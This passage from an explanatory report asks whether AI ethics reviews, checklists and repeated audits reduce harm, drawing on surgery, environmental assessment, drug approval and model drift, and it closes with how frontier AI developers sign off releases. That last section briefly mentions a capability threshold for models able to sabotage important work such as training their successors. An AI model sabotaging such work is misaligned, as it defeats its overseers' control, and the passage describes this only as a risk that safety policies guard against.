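The database also has no comparison group, because it contains only things that went wrong. If 99.6% of harmless systems had no assessment either, the lack of one would not help predict harm.

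Mumtaz and colleagues also found that organisations had detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, while outsiders such as journalists and users had found the other 456. There was evidence of at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule in about 88% of the incidents found internally, compared with 5% of the rest. But how an incident was found was itself one of the signs of compliance, so this difference is partly true by definition. The database probably also misses many incidents that companies found and fixed privately.

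The other study, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), compares warnings with harms, but not for the same systems. Developers who share models on the site Hugging Face can describe each model and its limits in a document called a model card. The study examined about 460,000 of these cards and compared the risks that developers listed with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

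| Kind of risk | Share of developers' warnings | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Faults and limited ability | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The two kinds of risk that developers mentioned most often account for about half of the recorded harms, but developers rarely mentioned fraud and other malicious use. A checklist based on their usual concerns could therefore miss this common kind of harm, even if people answered it honestly.

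But this comparison does not show whether a model with a long list of warnings is more likely to hurt someone than a model with a short one. The incidents mostly come from news reports, which tend to miss slow or hidden harms, and they may involve different models from those on Hugging Face. Most of the cards' risk sections were also left unfilled. Of the 64,116 cards with such a section, 52,983 kept the template's request for information.

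### Why company surveys cannot settle the question

Researchers can use company surveys to ask about governance and incidents at the same time. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large companies in early 2024. To measure governance, they scored each company from 0 to 100 on its policies and on the safeguards it had put in place.

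Surveying executives is a reasonable way to find out which practices companies report. But the scores rely on executives' accounts of their own companies, and an executive may not know how carefully a team several levels down completes its forms. If the same executive also reports the number of incidents and wants the company to look good, they can overstate the safeguards and understate the failures. A survey could then find fewer incidents at companies with higher governance scores even if governance made no difference.

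Companies may count incidents differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no consistent definition of an AI incident. Some definitions include near misses, while others require harm. It is also unclear whether a fault that affects a thousand people is one incident or a thousand.

Uneven monitoring distorts comparisons between companies too. A company that detects 8 of its 10 incidents will report more incidents than a company that detects 3 of its 20. Automated monitoring doesn't remove this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

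A company may set up an ethics committee because it has just had a scandal, which would make committees look harmful. A company with few AI products may have few incidents whatever its policies are. Consultancies that sell governance advice benefit from a finding that governance works, which is a reason to check their methods closely but not to assume they are wrong.

A more convincing study would follow the same companies for several years, record their checks before any incidents happened, and have outsiders count the incidents using one definition. It would also need data on how many AI systems each company had released and how many people used them. Otherwise, a company could appear safer just because it had fewer customers.

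## What surgery, environmental assessment and drug approval have measured

Three older fields have the outcome records that AI ethics lacks. Surgeons have tested whether a checklist reduces deaths and complications. Auditors have compared finished building projects with the forecasts in their environmental assessments. Drug regulators track the dangers that emerge after a medicine has passed a far stricter check than any ethics form. Each field differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

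### A checklist for every operation

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Many items concern physical steps. For example, staff confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that no sponges or needles are missing. Others are about communication, such as having everyone introduce themselves by name and role.

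Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They recorded deaths and major complications in one group of patients before introducing the checklist and in a second group afterwards.

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after.

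Neither study had a control group, so other changes over the same period could have affected the results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, dealt with this by introducing the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, three to four weeks apart. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, researchers can compare specialties already using the checklist with those still waiting for it, and so separate its effect from changes that affect all of them.

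| | Eight hospitals (Haynes) | Ontario (Urbach) | Norway (Haugen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 | 2 |
| Cases without the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Cases with the checklist | 3,955 | 106,370 | 2,263 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

Chance could explain the falls in deaths in Ontario and Norway and the tiny fall in complications in Ontario. The studies defined complications differently, so the changes within each study are more informative than the differences between studies.

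The Norwegian trial has the best design of the three, but it randomised only five specialties rather than individual patients. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of cases without the checklist and 55% of cases with it. The benefit remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty and the passage of time. They did not calculate how similar outcomes were within each specialty, so the uncertainty is probably larger than they reported. The 11.5% in the table covers only operations in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. Including all 3,083 operations after its introduction reduces the improvement from 8.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

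Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps, including antibiotics and sponge counts. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital in a poorer country, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. You would expect this if the checklist gets people to take useful steps they had often skipped.

At a hospital in a richer country, however, staff completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

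### Why the surgical results conflict

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks. They reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted these self-reported figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

Researchers who watch operations generally see staff complete fewer items than the hospital's records show. At one New Zealand hospital, staff almost always left out the final set of checks. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found that staff at a children's hospital often failed to follow individual items, and blamed how the hospital had introduced the list.

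Periop Leader, a publication for operating-room managers, summarises a study of 591 operations in which staff went through about 96% of checklist items but completed only about 80% purposefully. Purposeful completion was slightly lower in operations with a delay (77.1%) than in those without one (80.5%), but the share of items staff went through was about the same in both, so counting ticks alone would not have shown the difference. The difference was small, and most of the delays came from missing or broken equipment rather than injuries to patients.

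Comparing operations where staff completed the checklist with those where they didn't can also exaggerate its benefit. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete checklist and 57% higher for patients with none. The lack of a checklist can hardly explain the higher odds, because patients in the earlier period had none either. More likely, staff skipped it in emergencies, when patients were already in greater danger.

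Three months may also have been too short for Ontario's staff to change their habits. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites Australian research in which deaths fell by 23% over about five years, and an Italian study that found fewer deaths within 90 days of surgery but no difference within 30. But surgery tends to get safer over time, so in a long before-and-after study, other improvements can account for some of the fall in deaths. Haynes and colleagues also started collecting results in the first week of use and still found a large effect, so slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

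The true effect may also be smaller than the early results suggested. Thousands of hospitals have adopted surgical checklists. Some will have improved by chance, and those hospitals are more likely to publish their results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found mixed results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies, none of them randomised.

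Ontario's results do not rule out a useful benefit. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. If the checklist caused the whole fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, it prevented about 64 deaths in the three months studied. Ontario also had less room for improvement, partly because 61% of the operations were day surgery.

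The surgical checklist probably does some good on average, but less than the eight-hospital study suggested. The benefit is likely to be larger where complications are common and staff change what they do.

### How an operation differs from an AI launch

These results are encouraging for checklists in general, but surgical staff repeat their checklist at every operation, so they get practice and each patient benefits from a new check. A team completes a launch checklist only once, and the people who use the system a year later depend on the same answers.

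Many items on surgical checklists are also easy to verify. A nurse can count sponges, and everyone in the room can see whether the monitor works. It is much harder to tell whether a team has properly considered how its product might affect minorities. Some AI checklist items are easier to verify, such as whether the team has tried switching the model off.

Surgeons also know which remedies work. Earlier trials had shown that giving antibiotics at the right time prevents infections, so a reminder to give them on time has a clear benefit. An AI team that notices its product could make people dependent on it may have no equally reliable fix.

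Organisations could copy the Norwegian trial's design more easily than its checklist. A company that already plans to introduce an ethics form could give it to departments in random order and compare those using it with those still waiting. Few companies have enough AI projects for such a trial, so several would probably need to combine their results.

### Whether environmental forecasts come true

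Many governments require a forecast of a large development's environmental effects before approving it. Such a forecast resembles an AI impact assessment more closely than a surgical checklist does, because someone writes down the likely harms before the project exists. An auditor can later compare the forecast with what happened.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) audited 865 predictions about the environmental impacts of 28 UK projects, using site visits, interviews and documents.

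| Result | Predictions | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

The auditors could check 488 predictions, and 79% of those were accurate or nearly so. They could not check almost half of what the assessments predicted, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the timing was a problem. If people tend to write vaguely when they are unsure, the accuracy rate for all the predictions could be well below 79%.

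Vague wording can also make a forecast look accurate. An earlier audit of 239 forecasts from 29 US environmental impact statements found that few were clearly wrong, but only 30% were close to the actual result without any qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were too vague to be wrong.

Australian results appear to be worse than British ones. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 Australian environmental impact statements and reported in 1991 that their predictions were less than 50% accurate. The difference may reflect how auditors scored accuracy rather than how skilled the forecasters were, since an auditor who accepts "nearly accurate" predictions will report a higher figure than one who compares exact measurements.

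Assessors seem better at predicting the kinds of harm than their size. The British auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, and the American audit also found few. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says that assessments rarely miss an impact completely but often over- or underestimate impacts. However, auditors who start from a list of predictions may overlook effects that are not on it, especially slow ones.

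All 28 British projects in these audits had received planning permission. If officials rejected a project because of an alarming forecast, nobody could find out whether the forecast was right. AI companies would have the same problem checking warnings about systems they had decided not to release.

The treatment paradox applies here too, because a developer may prevent the pollution that an assessment predicted. The audits test only the forecasts, so they don't show whether writing the assessments protected the environment.

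Environmental forecasts should be easier to check than most forecasts about AI. Noise and water quality have standard measurements, and a finished road stays in the same place. AI developers, by contrast, may change a system every few weeks, and customers may use it for purposes its developers never considered. If almost half of the British predictions were impossible to check, the share for AI assessments could easily be higher. Few of the NeurIPS impact statements, for example, mentioned when an effect might happen.

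Environmental assessors have known about these problems for decades, but checking forecasts against results still isn't routine. EIANZ mentions only "a handful of studies" of accuracy and notes that reports tend to avoid expressing uncertainty. The International Association for Impact Assessment is inviting researchers to compare outcomes with predictions at its 2027 conference, in a session described in *From Prediction to Performance*. Requiring organisations to write clear forecasts does not ensure that anyone will check them later.

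### What drug trials miss

Drug approval is a much more demanding check than an ethics form. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA has traditionally required companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective, generally through at least two well-controlled trials. Faster approval routes often allow fewer and shorter trials.

About a third of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, according to research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The most common action was a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. The review also cites an older study in which half of new boxed warnings appeared within seven years of a drug's introduction.

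*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers a more recent group, the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, or 69%, and for half of those drugs the first action came within 2.2 years. Thirty-three drugs received new warnings or precautions, six received boxed warnings, four were the subject of safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons, with some drugs counted in more than one category.

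The 69% includes routine additions to the label, and only 12% of the cancer drugs received a new boxed warning, so these figures don't show that cancer drugs with accelerated approval are twice as dangerous as the earlier drugs. Faster approval may contribute to later safety problems, because shorter trials leave more to discover. But there is confounding by indication here too, because regulators also use faster routes for serious diseases, where doctors accept more dangerous treatments.

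A later warning does not necessarily mean that the FDA was wrong to approve the drug. Most of these drugs stayed on the market, and doctors could use the new information to prescribe them more safely. The figures measure how much the original check left undiscovered.

Drug trials will inevitably miss some harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. Once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have had liver failure. Running the trial more carefully would not help much, because the main problem is its size. Trials can also miss harms that take years to appear or that mainly affect groups that the trial did not include.

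The FDA usually requires more research on a drug after approving it. It required at least one follow-up study for 97 (88%) of the 110 new drugs and biological medicines it approved between 2009 and 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

Follow-up studies sometimes find little new. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 compulsory studies in South Korea. In the 22 that measured effectiveness, the results never differed significantly from those of the original trials. Several studies also reported little or no new safety information. However, none had a comparison group, so they were poorly suited to detecting a small increase in a common illness.

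The one-third figure for drugs is not an estimate of how many approved AI systems will cause harm. Some serious drug side effects are too rare for any realistic trial to find, but some AI failures are much easier to detect. For example, a simple test before launch could reveal that a face recognition system makes far more mistakes with dark-skinned people.

In other ways, AI is harder to check than a drug. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, while developers can update a model or connect it to new tools. An ethics questionnaire also usually involves no trial. If two controlled trials leave so much undiscovered, an organisation has little reason to treat a completed questionnaire as clearance.

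### Turning a question into something people can check

An organisation could use these lessons to rewrite its own checklist. For example, deon includes an item on whether the team has tested its results for fairness across groups. A team with a hiring program could answer "yes" after a quick test that nobody else has seen. The organisation could instead have someone outside the team check the test results, much as surgical staff confirm the sponge count aloud.

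The team could also write a forecast specific enough to turn out wrong, such as that the program will wrongly reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants from any ethnic group in its first six months. The team would need to decide in advance who counts as qualified and who will check a sample of the rejections. A forecast that "the program may disadvantage some applicants" is less useful because it will look correct almost whatever happens.

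Even a correct forecast and an honestly conducted test could miss a rare failure, such as a program that mishandles job applications with an unusual foreign qualification. The employer would find out only if someone kept checking after launch.

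## Why a pass goes out of date and what repeated review adds

A review covers a system's software, data, users and purpose at the time of the review. When any of these changes, a pass that was correct at launch may no longer apply.

### How a correct pass stops applying

Software updates are the most obvious reason a pass goes out of date. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. When the lender retrains the model six months later, the gap in approval rates between groups grows past the limit that would have blocked the launch. The lender doesn't notice because it no longer measures the gap, and its dashboard looks normal because overall accuracy hasn't changed.

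The data can also shift while the software stays the same. A model learns patterns from past records. Those patterns may stop holding if nurses start entering blood pressure readings later in the day, or if a lender expands into a region with younger applicants, and the program keeps running without showing an error.

New users and new uses can have the same effect. A company might build a chatbot for its own engineers and later offer it to the public, including children. Or recruiters might at first treat a program's score as one factor among several, then rely on it alone when applications pile up. The program has not changed, but a wrong score can now determine by itself whether someone gets an interview.

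Wider use exposes rare faults, much as it exposes a drug's rare side effects. A fault that affects one use in 100,000 will probably not show up in a small pilot, but at a million uses a week it will appear about ten times a week. The reviewers who missed it had little chance of finding it. This is one reason *The Gold in Bias* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring after launch.

### What happens to accuracy and fairness over the years

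Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied three models that predict which patients will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and checked the predictions every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covers 1.74 million operations.

At the start, all three models were more accurate for women than for men, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points. Over the ten years, the gap widened for all three. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. A fairness review in 2013 could have measured the original gaps correctly without predicting these changes.

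Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, which a monitoring program adjusted whenever the predicted risks drifted too far from what happened to patients.

| Prediction | Adjustments in ten years | Accuracy gap between women and men, no adjustments | Same gap, with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Widened | Widened less |
| Unexpected return to hospital | 6 | Widened | Stayed close to its original size |
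| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened | Widened about as much |

The adjustments had mixed effects on fairness partly because the monitoring program pooled all patients, and 91% of the operations were on men. In the unadjusted pneumonia model, the risk estimates had become less reliable for men, which narrowed the gap in reliability between the sexes. The adjustments helped men more than women, so the gap was larger than without them. A reviewer who looked only at the gap would call that a setback, even though the adjustments made the estimates more reliable overall.

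These were research models that no doctor used, and the analysis was exploratory. But the study is good evidence that a re-check can miss a fairness problem if it measures only overall performance.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four AI systems in everyday use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. During that time, nobody retrained them, changed their alert thresholds or gave them a new purpose. All four had met their targets before launch but became less reliable afterwards.

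| What the system predicts | AUC before launch | AUC after the first six months | Calibration slope before launch | Calibration slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis at a specialist clinic | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

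AUC measures how well a system ranks patients by risk, and the calibration slope measures whether its risk estimates are the right size. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means the estimates are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated. In the first two systems, AUC fell by only 0.01 during the first six months while the slope dropped to 0.88 and 0.86, so a re-check of the ranking alone would have found little wrong at that point.

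Some of the decline may be a treatment paradox, because staff could see the systems' output and act on it. The decline also coincided with a rise in missing inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the system ran, which suggests that changes in how staff recorded data played a part. The study covers one organisation and did not measure harm to patients.

Model performance often declines over time, but not always. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research in which performance got worse over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a study of four medical models over two and a half years, in which the decline was most noticeable at one year.

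A failed review can go out of date too. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, although there is no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to close the gap. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, but that alone would only have cut the gap to about 3 points. Something else probably changed as well, but the data don't show what. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an AI auditing company that would benefit from demand for continuous checks.

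### How long a pass lasts

Both the frequency and the quality of re-checks matter, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose a company releases a new version of a system every two weeks, or 26 times a year, and each release has a 2% chance of changing the system beyond what the reviewers approved. Without further checks, the chance that the original pass still applies at the end of the year is 0.98²⁶, or about 59%.

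The model assumes that releases are independent of each other and that only a release can invalidate a pass. It also assumes that a lapse lasts until a re-check catches it and that the team then fixes it immediately. The table gives the chance that the pass still applies just before the last re-check of the year.

| Re-checks | Lapses that each re-check catches | Chance that the pass still applies |
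|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59% |
| Quarterly | All | 88% |
| Quarterly | A random half | 79% |
| Monthly | A random half | 92% |
| Quarterly | Always the same half | 72% |
| Monthly | Always the same half | 75% |

With quarterly re-checks that catch every lapse, the chance that a project still meets the checklist never falls below about 88%. If each re-check catches only half of the lapses, that chance drops to 79% by the end of the year. Monthly re-checks that catch half of the lapses do better than perfect quarterly ones, because a lapse missed one month has another 50% chance of being caught the next.

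That advantage mostly disappears if re-checks keep missing the same things. If the form has no question about age discrimination, every re-check will miss it. In the last two rows of the table, re-checks always catch one kind of lapse and never catch another that is equally common, so tripling the number of re-checks raises the figure by only three percentage points.

In Barcelona, too, an audit could have passed the system every year if it had checked only overall totals. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men.

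The 2% in the model is invented, and both the real figure and the number of releases would vary between products. A team with two releases a year would have a 96% chance of keeping a valid pass without re-checks, so compulsory quarterly reviews would mostly waste its time.

The model also doesn't account for shifts in the data. Kopanitsa's four systems had no updates, so the model would wrongly give each a 100% chance of still matching its original review. But many systems that have moved outside their original review will turn out to be safe, so a lapse doesn't necessarily mean harm.

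### What should set off a new review

An organisation can repeat a review on a schedule, after a change to the system or after an incident. New York City's law on hiring algorithms uses a schedule. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) that employers must complete a "bias audit" within the year before they use such an algorithm. A schedule is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether the date has passed. But a problem that appears soon after an audit can go undetected for most of a year, and a team that releases every two weeks will put out about 26 versions between yearly audits.

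Reviewing a system after a change focuses effort on the moments when people have altered it, but someone has to notice the change and decide that it is big enough to count. Canada's rules already required this kind of review when ArriveCAN gained a customs declaration, apparently without a new assessment. A customer may also not know when a supplier changes its software. The Barcelona agency used another company's recruitment platform and had no access to its rules for matching and ranking candidates. And if the data shift while the software stays the same, as in Kopanitsa's study, nothing triggers a review.

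Reviews after an incident respond to real harm, but they can happen only after somebody has been harmed and has connected the harm to the system. A rejected job applicant sees one decision, not the pattern across thousands. Even in medicine, where records are relatively good, it took two to eight weeks to confirm whether the diagnostic system in Kopanitsa's study was right.

Complaints can also fail to reach the regulator. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a New York State Comptroller audit in which 75% of test calls to the city's helpline about hiring algorithms never reached DCWP. A regulator that waits for complaints would not have known about these cases.

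Companies can use all three triggers together, since each can catch problems that the others miss. They can also add a simpler early warning by counting missing inputs, which a computer can do before patients' outcomes are known. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late data were more closely linked to worsening risk estimates than changes in the patient population were. A team could decide before launch how large a rise in missing inputs should trigger a full review.

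Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, likewise include designing performance monitoring and "health checks" among the tasks in their framework for managing AI systems. They tested the framework with a large Finnish financial company. The tasks are sensible, but listing them does not show that doing them prevents harm.

### Whether repeated checks lead to improvements

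Finding a problem again helps only if someone fixes it. A public audit of commercial face analysis software found that it misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women especially often. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini later repeated the audit to see whether companies had fixed this. The companies named in the first audit had smaller gaps in error rates between groups than companies it had not covered.

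In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji and colleagues found the same pattern with a different set of photos. Amazon and Microsoft had both released updated software after public audits of gender classification, and their products now had smaller gaps on that task than on the others tested.

Public audits probably push companies to fix specific faults, but Raji and colleagues warn that companies may concentrate on the audited task and neglect others. The evidence isn't from a randomised trial, and the companies that auditors chose first may have had more money to spend on improvements. Those companies also faced bad publicity, which a private internal re-check does not bring.

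The evidence from health care is much stronger. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often doctors or nurses follow recommended practice and reports the results to them. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* summarises a review of 140 randomised trials by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The median improvement was 4.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points. If 60 of every 100 patients were getting the recommended care, a typical programme would raise that to about 64. A quarter of the programmes had no effect or made things worse.

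Feedback tended to work better when people received it more than once, when it came from a supervisor or colleague, and when it included a clear target and a plan. These findings come from comparing different trials. The trials with repeated feedback may have differed in other ways, so the findings don't prove that repetition itself helped.

The figures also come from an older edition of the review, and *Identifying behaviour change techniques in 287 randomized controlled trials* (Crawshaw, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) drew on about twice as many trials. The main result may not change much, however, because *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* reports that three Cochrane reviews over ten years all found small but potentially important improvements.

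AI teams might respond less well than doctors because they may lack both an agreed standard to meet and the power to delay a release.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review repeats its checks before a project starts. Researchers who apply for certain grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to reducing them. A panel of academics from different fields discusses the plan with them and helps them revise it. The researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein says the idea came from an email by a colleague, who pointed out that ordinary ethics boards consider risks to a study's participants but not to society.

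This process has two advantages over a typical launch checklist: researchers can still change their plans easily, and the panel controls access to funding they need. However, its first evaluation covered one year and relied on surveys and interviews, which can show whether researchers found the process useful but not whether the resulting technology caused less harm. A review before funding also can't detect problems that develop after people start using the technology.

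A repeat review can at least show whether an organisation followed earlier advice. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the State Comptroller found New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how the government should use AI. Without the follow-up review, the public would have had no independent account of what the city did about those recommendations.

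### The costs of checking again

The research interns in the study by Deng, Barocas and Vaughan spent an average of 81 minutes on their impact assessment. Repeating it for 26 releases a year would take each person about 35 hours. Quarterly assessments would take between five and six hours a year, and a shorter form covering only what had changed would take less.

People may also start to answer out of habit, as Boyd suspected. Copying last quarter's answers is especially easy, and a folder of identical forms could make managers more confident than a single form would, without giving them better reason to be.

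More reviews also produce more false alarms. In the invented organisation from earlier, the checklist passed 82% of harmless projects. If the checklist were repeated every quarter, with the same error rate and independent errors, about 55% of harmless projects would receive at least one false alarm within a year. With monthly reviews, the figure would be over 90%. The real figures would probably be lower, because reviewers who passed a project once are likely to pass it again if nothing has changed. But this also makes them less likely to catch a danger they missed the first time.

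US ethics boards used to have to review approved studies with human participants at least once a year. In 2018, revised rules dropped that requirement for much minimal-risk research, partly to reduce this kind of burden. Researchers still had to get approval for changes to a study and report unexpected problems.

This makes sense for a low-risk survey whose questions stay the same. It would be riskier for an AI system, which can become less reliable even if no one deliberately changes it. This happened to Kopanitsa's systems, and the problem could have gone unnoticed for months.

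### New York's yearly audits

New York's hiring law is a useful test of mandatory repeated review because it has required yearly audits since July 2023. An independent auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each group defined by sex and race, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a hiring program selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York's law sets no minimum. It requires employers to publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such a program.

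For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if a program plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Two employers using identical software could reach different conclusions about whether they needed an audit.

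Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer. By early November 2024, they had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, and had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also noticed that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. When this happens, outsiders lose a major benefit of yearly audits, the ability to compare one year with the next.

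The city's checks were also weak. According to DLA Piper, DCWP reviewed 32 published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Both were checking whether companies had followed the rules, which is easier than measuring bias from scratch. In the model above, if quarterly re-checks caught only one lapse in 17, the pass would have a 62% chance of still applying at the end of the year, only slightly better than the 59% with no re-checks.

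New York's experience is a stronger argument against vague scope and weak enforcement than against repeated review. Some employers may have improved or abandoned a biased program after a private audit without this appearing in the public record. But Wright and colleagues concluded that the available evidence was not enough to establish whether the law had reduced or increased discrimination.

Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has gained money, staff and technical expertise, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

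### Comparing one review with several

Nobody seems to have directly compared harm from AI systems that had one ethics review with harm from similar systems that had several. Davis and colleagues came closest, but they compared models with and without automatic adjustments and used no ethics forms.

Researchers could start by testing review schedules on old records. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) trains an initial model on loans issued through 2009, then tests different retraining policies on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. Each policy can use only information a lender would have had at the time. A similar study could apply yearly, quarterly and change-based reviews to the same records and measure how long each would have left an unfair model in use.

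That study would be fairly cheap, but it could not show whether a real team would act on the findings. To test that, a company could randomly assign similar systems to one review at launch or to quarterly reviews, and have outsiders look equally hard for harm in both groups.

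## How frontier AI models are signed off and what followed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers test them before release under written rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted one.

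The frameworks mainly deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies largely leave everyday harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, to other policies.

### The steps before a release

Each framework sets capability thresholds, abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers models with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. A model crosses the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers this threshold met if it sees AI progress double in speed, or expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

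OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) says the framework remains the foundation of its approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets capability levels.

The company tests whether the new model has reached a threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger security against theft of the model. Staff then write up the evidence. At OpenAI, approval is based on one report about the model's abilities and another about its safeguards, according to The Decoder.

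Senior managers sign off on frontier models. OpenAI's leaders act on advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, but need approval from both only if a major part of their argument is that other companies' models already create much of the risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, calls the framework's governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgment.

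Unlike many of the ethics staff in the interview studies, these people can stop a release, but they also run the business that profits from it.

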